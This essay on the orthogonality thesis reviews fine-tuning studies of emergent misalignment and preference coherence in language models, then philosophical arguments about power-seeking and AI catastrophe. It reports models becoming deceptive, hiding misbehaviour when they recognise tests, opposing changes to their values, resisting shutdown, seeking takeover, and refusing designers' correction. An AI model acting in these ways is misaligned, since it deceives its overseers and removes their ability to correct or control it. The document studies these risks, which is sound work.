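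A model might give bad answers because fine-tuning damaged its abilities. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, checked for this in eight models, which they fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. For twelve of the datasets, they trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and calculated each change as a share of the largest possible increase:

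Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before fine-tuning and 80% afterwards, Δ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. In the table, the shift is Δ averaged over behaviours and datasets. Capability is the average score on tests of science knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Coherence is the share of answers that made sense. The researchers excluded the rest when they measured misalignment.

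| Model | Shift towards misalignment | Change in capability (percentage points) | Change in coherence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
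| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Lost capability may explain part of the result for Ministral-3-14B. It is less likely to explain the results for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, whose test scores rose slightly while their behaviour became clearly worse. But these three also gave more incoherent answers, so something besides their disposition had changed. The tests don't cover long-term planning, which is central to intelligence in Bostrom's sense.

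Averages can hide changes in particular skills. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that a model became much worse at counting words after training on one misalignment dataset, slightly worse after training on another, and better after training on bad medical advice. Training the model to count words reduced misalignment in the first two cases but not in the third. This suggests that damaged skills and misalignment are sometimes connected, though the medical case shows that a model can become misaligned without losing this skill.

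Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its shift. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but this may be because their fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so they could not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

If the dispositions of language models count as goals, these experiments are evidence against a necessity claim that applies to systems as capable as today's models. A short final stage of training changed behaviour a great deal and test scores only a little. This supports part of the process orthogonality thesis, that one stage of development can make a system capable while another shapes its goals. But training that targeted one bad habit changed many others, so a model's dispositions seem to be connected to one another even when they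 are only loosely connected to its capability. The experiments therefore don't show that each goal can vary on its own.

### Did the models' goals change?

A model that recommends robbing a bank might want to cause harm, or it might be imitating the kind of character who gives such advice. Wang and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, and looked for features that became more active after training on bad answers. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most important represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The written reasoning of some models trained by reinforcement learning also included references to playing a "bad boy".

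This evidence is stronger than evidence from behaviour alone, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw the expected effect. But a feature that makes a model act like a villain need not represent an outcome the villain is trying to bring about. By Armstrong's informal test, an agent whose goal is to cause harm would do so from very different starting positions. The models trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers about a third of the time and acceptable ones otherwise. That is weak evidence of such a goal, although a cunning agent might also behave well most of the time.

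The change can also depend on superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a model on risky financial advice and on safe advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. They also found no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test that uses harmful requests, so the model had mainly become worse at answering harmless questions safely.

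Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on misalignment often reads too much into what models do, because of vague concepts, fragile datasets and too few experiments that test causes. For emergent misalignment, a better test of goals would give a model tasks in which causing harm requires different actions each time, and check whether it keeps finding them. If it did, and still planned as well as a harmless copy, the two models would be a much clearer example of the same level of intelligence combined with different goals.

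### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

Researchers have also compared models of different capability and looked for trends. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function that would explain each model's choices. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is:

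P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1 and y an average of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models' preferences formed fewer cycles like that of Omohundro's traveller. If a model chose between each pair of outcomes at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

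These results fit Omohundro's and Taylor's expectation that more capable agents will have more consistent preferences, but they don't show that intelligence makes particular goals more likely.

Later studies confirm that language models can give consistent answers, but cast doubt on whether those answers reveal stable goals. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utility functions fitted to seven models' choices correctly predicted other choices 94.4% of the time on average, but the paper also reports a gap between the models' stated preferences and their behavior.

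Answers can also depend on how researchers ask. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about values varied greatly when only the order of the options or the response format changed. To account for order, Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the results. This removes a simple bias towards the first option, but it makes unstable preferences look steadier. For example, a model that chooses x 90% of the time when x comes first and 50% when it comes second is recorded as having a 70% preference for x.

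*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries changed with context. A model that ranks outcomes one way as a tutor and another way as a business assistant might have consistent preferences in each role without a single utility function. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found large inconsistencies when models had to assign numerical values to things, although it notes that people's stated willingness to pay is inconsistent too.

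*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that each model may have several rankings. Suppose a model uses one of three rankings of x, y and z, each a third of the time:

- x, then y, then z
- y, then z, then x
- z, then x, then y

Suppose a model chooses between options by picking one of three rankings at random, each equally likely: x > y > z, y > z > x, or z > x > y. It will choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two-thirds of the time each. Its usual choices form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. If some models work this way, they may not have a single final goal.

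### Do their preferences become more similar?

Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even across model families. This result bears most directly on evidential claims because it suggests that capability helps to predict a model's preferences. If those preferences count as goals, the result is evidence that capability and goals are not independent in models produced by this process.

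The similarity between models' preferences doesn't establish convergence in Armstrong's sense, which requires that people would fail if they tried to build a superintelligence with some other goal. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of citizens, and the change carried over to new questions. They suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping training data. If so, equally capable systems with different training might not share these preferences.

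The similarity may also be limited to certain topics. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine models for preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model was consistent with itself, but models from different families and of different sizes disagreed substantially, even about the most popular options. Perhaps developers and internet text push models towards similar opinions about war or shutting down AI but not about restaurants. However, the models generated these preferences as stand-ins for survey respondents, so the preferences may have little to do with what the models themselves would pursue.

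Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's present preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to large reversals, as the argument for goal preservation would lead us to expect. But the models were only stating preferences, and the researchers say the results don't show that present-day models actively resist changes to their values.

### Do more capable models make more consistent mistakes?

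If a capable system consistently pursued the wrong goal, its failures should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail in this way. They gave each model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a value of 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

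A model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, so its total error is 10 and its error-incoherence is 0.1. A larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0.5, so its total error is 1.5 and its error-incoherence is about 0.33. The larger model's answers vary less, but that variance makes up a larger share of its total error.

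The researchers tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their mistakes became. This held even when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question, so the pattern wasn't only because harder questions take longer.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent mistakes on easy questions and somewhat less coherent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

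Averaging several answers made the errors more consistent. If a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging 16 independent answers reduces the variance to 0.25 and the error-incoherence to 0.2. A designer could therefore make a system more consistent by having it check its work, but the researchers point out that a system often cannot undo an action in the real world and try again.

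Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their experiments support only part of this conclusion. Most of the tasks had a correct answer, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives fitted those tasks reasonably well. They acknowledge that if developers train a system towards the wrong objective, the resulting bias could come to dominate its errors as it improves. Inconsistent errors are also compatible with a stable goal, just as a chess player may want to win every game and blunder differently in each one.

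For the same reason, this study and that of Mazeika and colleagues can both be right. As a model becomes more capable, it might rank outcomes more consistently when asked for its preferences, but still vary in how it tries to solve hard problems. Neither finding shows what a highly intelligent agent would want.

### Can we generalise to other kinds of agent?

Most of the AI evidence comes from language models trained on large amounts of human writing, which could affect the results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found internal features that could cause an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with those features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. A model that learns to give bad advice may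 become villainous partly because its training data includes villains who give bad advice. An equally intelligent system that had never been trained on human stories might learn to give bad advice about cars without changing in any other way.

Earlier training also seems to affect how a model responds to fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict some of the differences in its answers afterward.

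Models share so much data and so many training methods that a study may contain fewer independent observations than the number of models it tests. Suppose a study measures a preference in 23 models, and this overlap gives each pair a correlation of 0.5. For estimating the average preference of all such models, the 23 are equivalent to only 23/(1 + 22 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent models. With this correlation, the number would stay below 2 however many models were added.

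The effect of capability is also hard to isolate. More capable models usually have more parameters, have learned from more data and have often been trained more carefully in how to behave. A trend across models might come from any of these. Fine-tuning experiments avoid part of this problem because they compare copies of one model, but they measure the effect of changing the training data, not of making a system more intelligent.

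Tests may also become less informative as models improve. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which some treatments for emergent misalignment only hid it. The treated models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. A model that can tell when it is being tested could also pass tests and misbehave in real use. Suppose 10% of weaker models and 10% of stronger models would behave badly in real use, but half of the badly behaved stronger models recognise tests and behave well during them. The tests would find bad behaviour in 10% of the weaker models and only 5% of the stronger ones.

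## Which claim does the argument for AI catastrophe need?

Much of the interest in how intelligence and goals are related comes from an argument that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
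3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They trace the first premise to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The second premise is a reason not to assume it would be docile.

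### What the possibility claim contributes

The possibility claim is a reply to anyone who accepts the first premise but doesn't worry because they expect such a clever machine to be good. If a highly intelligent agent could have a terrible goal, intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Armstrong said his defence of the thesis would succeed if it forced people with this expectation to argue for it instead of assuming it.

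The possibility claim also answers pessimists who think that any AI, however people build it, will care only about its own survival. The Alignment Forum's article on orthogonality uses the thesis to support two practical conclusions. The first is that it is possible to build a nice AI, and the second is that people could try and fail, and the AI wouldn't then decide to be nice by itself. The first conclusion also requires that humans can find and build a benevolent design, not only that one exists.

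Neither conclusion gives a probability of disaster. Even reading "orthogonal" as "not correlated" wouldn't imply that aligning AI is extremely unlikely, although *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* claims it would. If every AI that people built had good goals, there would be no correlation between intelligence and good goals, because the goals would never vary.

The word "risk" in the conclusion is ambiguous. Haggstrom takes it to mean any probability above zero, which could be as low as one in a trillion. The two premises may not establish even that, since a goal could be possible in principle without any human method ever producing it. Haggstrom's own estimate of the risk over the next hundred years is similar to the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, but he defends it in a separate book and doesn't derive it from the two premises.

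### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. The argument would then be invalid, because the conclusion follows only if the word has the same meaning in both premises.

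They think that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence doesn't solve the problem. The second premise would then be true only of that part, while a superintelligence would have the other parts too, perhaps including an ability to judge goals. They therefore try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in a single sense throughout.

The first repair uses general intelligence in both premises. Müller and Cannon think this makes the second premise implausible. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to reject that goal. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same. They say that anyone who denies this would have to claim that such an intellect couldn't reflect on its goals, wouldn't do so, would never revise them, or would revise them without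 acting on the new ones. They reject all four claims because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Humans who revise their goals show that a general intelligence can do this, but not that every general intelligence must. Müller and Cannon also interpret the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals, which is much stronger than Bostrom's claim. An agent might reflect on its goals extremely well and still want paperclips afterwards. Armstrong's version of the thesis already covers AI systems that outperform people at nearly every task, so a defender could use it as the second premise without changing the meaning of "intelligence". The dispute would then be about whether such a system could understand ethics without being motivated by it.

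The second repair uses instrumental intelligence in both premises, and Müller and Cannon doubt the first premise. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, is superhuman at chess and Go, but it doesn't threaten humanity because it has no information about the world beyond the board. Omohundro imagined a chess computer that takes that world into account and seeks electricity and computing power to improve its play. Müller and Cannon argue that a machine able to widen its view of a problem in this way has something like general intelligence. They see no reason why it could work out that electricity is relevant but not that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

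They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may abandon a battle to win the war. The general is more flexible, but she has changed only an instrumental goal. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, just as Omohundro's computer considers actions beyond the board because its goal is still to win at chess.

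Müller and Cannon also consider two assumptions that could be added to the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so even a general intelligence would have no basis for preferring different goals. They say that people who warn about AI have neither stated nor justified this assumption. The second is that an AI might know what is right but lack any motivation to do it. They say this would need a substantial defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary, but it is better understood as one way for the thesis to be true than as a replacement for it.

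### Could an agent that can reason about everything fail to question its goals?

Haggstrom replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. An AI that wanted paperclips would have reason to study physics, psychology and even ethics, since all of them could help it predict and influence people. On this view, AlphaZero is harmless because its instrumental intelligence covers only a few games. A system with the same kind of intelligence could be dangerous if it could pursue goals across the whole world.

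He then goes through the four suggestions that Müller and Cannon reject. A superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, and it would act on whatever goals it had afterwards. How often it would reflect is an open question and may depend on its design. But he thinks it would rarely revise a final goal, because it would judge any revision by the goal it already had, as in the standard argument for goal preservation.

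Müller and Cannon illustrate their objection with a greatly improved Go program. People who fear AI imagine it thinking that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. They apparently don't imagine it thinking that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon suspect that the distinction between these two kinds of thought is arbitrary.

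Haggstrom answers that the program could consider all these thoughts but wouldn't have to accept them all. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. He argues that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false for an agent that cares only about Go, because to that agent "negative utility" just means winning fewer games.

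This relies too much on what words mean to the program. The program could judge that killing everyone would be wrong and still choose its actions only to win. Some of the thoughts Müller and Cannon list as inaccessible are also plain facts the program would need, such as that stabbing someone hurts them. The important distinction is whether a thought influences the program's choices.

An agent that can reason about everything can ask whether its goal is worth having, but it will usually judge this by the goal's own standard. The goal also determines what is relevant. A Go program has a reason to think about its power supply, because it needs power to win, but whether Go is worth playing usually isn't relevant to winning.

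The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Haggstrom why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't use a more fundamental standard of value. Haggstrom replied that if it did, its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He concedes that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. That assumption would be false if an objective morality existed that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey.

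His reply also works best for an agent with one clear goal. An AI with several vague or conflicting goals would have no single standard, so reflection might change its goals a great deal. Following a suggestion by Armstrong, Haggstrom describes an agent's goal as moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. The goal might be able to settle at almost any point, only at the one true morality, or at some intermediate number of points. In the intermediate case, where the goal settled would depend on where it started, so designers would have to find a starting goal that led to a good one.

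### Should judging ends count as intelligence?

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, the "instrumentality thesis" is the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has. The paper suggests an alternative, that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing is itself a form of intelligence. Machines with this ability could judge the goals people gave them, and might resist the ones they rejected. The paper treats the choice between the two conceptions as a question of values, namely whether people want subservient machines or ones that help decide what is worth doing.

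Müller and Cannon equate the instrumentality thesis with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but the first is about what "intelligence" means and the second is about which agents can exist. Adopting the broader definition of intelligence, like adopting a thick one, wouldn't make a brilliant paperclip maximizer any safer. Müller and Cannon themselves conclude that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, although they don't think it would be a general superintelligence.

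The proposal is more useful as advice about what to build. A machine that could judge goals might refuse to help a dictator, but it might also refuse to let its designers correct it if it thought their goals were bad. Whether this would make AI safer depends on how well the machine judged and whether it acted on its judgements.

### What a probabilistic argument must add

The argument that catastrophe is likely enough to worry about needs claims about the AI systems people will actually build. The table gives four such claims, with invented probabilities. Each probability assumes that someone has built a superintelligent AI and that the claims in the rows above are true.

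| Added premise | Claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Likely goals | The AI has a final goal that conflicts with human survival or freedom | 0.2 |
| Power-seeking | It tries to take control from humanity | 0.5 |
| Capability | It can succeed unless people stop it | 0.5 |
| Failure of correction | People do not stop it in time | 0.4 |

The probability of a catastrophe of this kind is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, or 1 in 50. If every superintelligence had to be good, the first probability would be zero and so would the result. The possibility claim removes that reason for setting the first probability to zero, but it doesn't determine its value. The orthogonality thesis could still be true if the first probability were 0.0002, which would make the result 1 in 50,000.

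The argument also doesn't need the full possibility claim. The danger would be the same even if no superintelligence could want to count blades of grass, as long as some of the goals that AI systems are likely to have are dangerous. The argument doesn't need the independence claim either. If a dangerous goal had a probability of 0.5 in moderately intelligent systems and 0.2 in superintelligent ones, intelligence would be evidence of better goals, but the calculation would still give 1 in 50.

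Joe Carlsmith made a fuller argument of this kind in a 2021 report. He considered six claims: that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents; that they will have strong incentives to do so; that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; that some misaligned agents will seek power over people; that this will end with humanity losing power altogether; and that this loss would be a catastrophe. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, he multiplied the probabilities of these steps and got about 5%, then raised his estimate to over 10% a year later.

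Christian Tarsney gives the orthogonality thesis a more limited role in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* If AI agents tend to seek power, developers would want to be confident that training has removed the tendency before they release a new system. They could be confident if high intelligence guaranteed an aversion to power, but the orthogonality thesis implies that it doesn't. The argument also requires alignment to be difficult, or at least difficult to verify in advance, and Tarsney is unsure whether it will be.

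### Would an AI with a bad goal seek power?

People who expect AI to seek power usually argue that power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney examines this using an imaginary agent with a random utility function. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. The imaginary agent is more likely to choose a situation that offers everything another does and more, and may take risks to get it.

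Most real choices involve giving something up, and it may then be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first situation, an agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome has an expected utility of 1 in the first situation and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which situation a random agent will probably choose.

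The prediction is clearer when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent that maximizes expected utility would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or gaining power meant giving up too much. The argument is therefore more informative about an AI that could take over the world than about one among many strong rivals. But Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. For example, if several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings.

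Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the catastrophe argument has to show that many AI agents will probably seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much stronger claim than that power is useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, an AI with slightly bad goals, such as caring too much about whether people drink green tea, might not be willing to overthrow humanity for them.

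Thorstad doubts that training will produce AI with goals bad enough to cause a catastrophe. Many examples of AI learning the wrong goal come from simple systems, such as one that collected keys instead of using them to open chests. Language models understand much more than these systems about what people want. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it said it wouldn't give everyone tumours to speed up its research.

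That answer is good evidence that the model understood why people would object, but weaker evidence of how an AI would act. The fine-tuning experiments that made GPT-4o misaligned suggest that further training may remove this kind of good judgement.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simple example, an agent can shut down and stay in a single state forever, or enter a room where it can move between several states. Most ways of assigning rewards to the states favour the room, because it gives the agent more options. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour Dreamland over the room.

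If real agents behaved like this, designers could keep them harmless by offering them Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states isn't a reliable way to predict its choices. This objection resembles the earlier one to counting possible goals. Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown is different from wanting to disempower humanity. Shutdown resistance helps explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to take control, but not why it would try.

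Tarsney's results and most of Thorstad's objections can both be right, because most agents with random goals could be drawn to power while training gives real systems goals that are far from random. Thorstad's objections also target particular arguments for power-seeking, so they are reasons to think it less likely but don't prove that it won't happen. In the invented example, someone persuaded by them to lower the probability of power-seeking from 0.5 to 0.25 would still give a superintelligent AI a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in this way.
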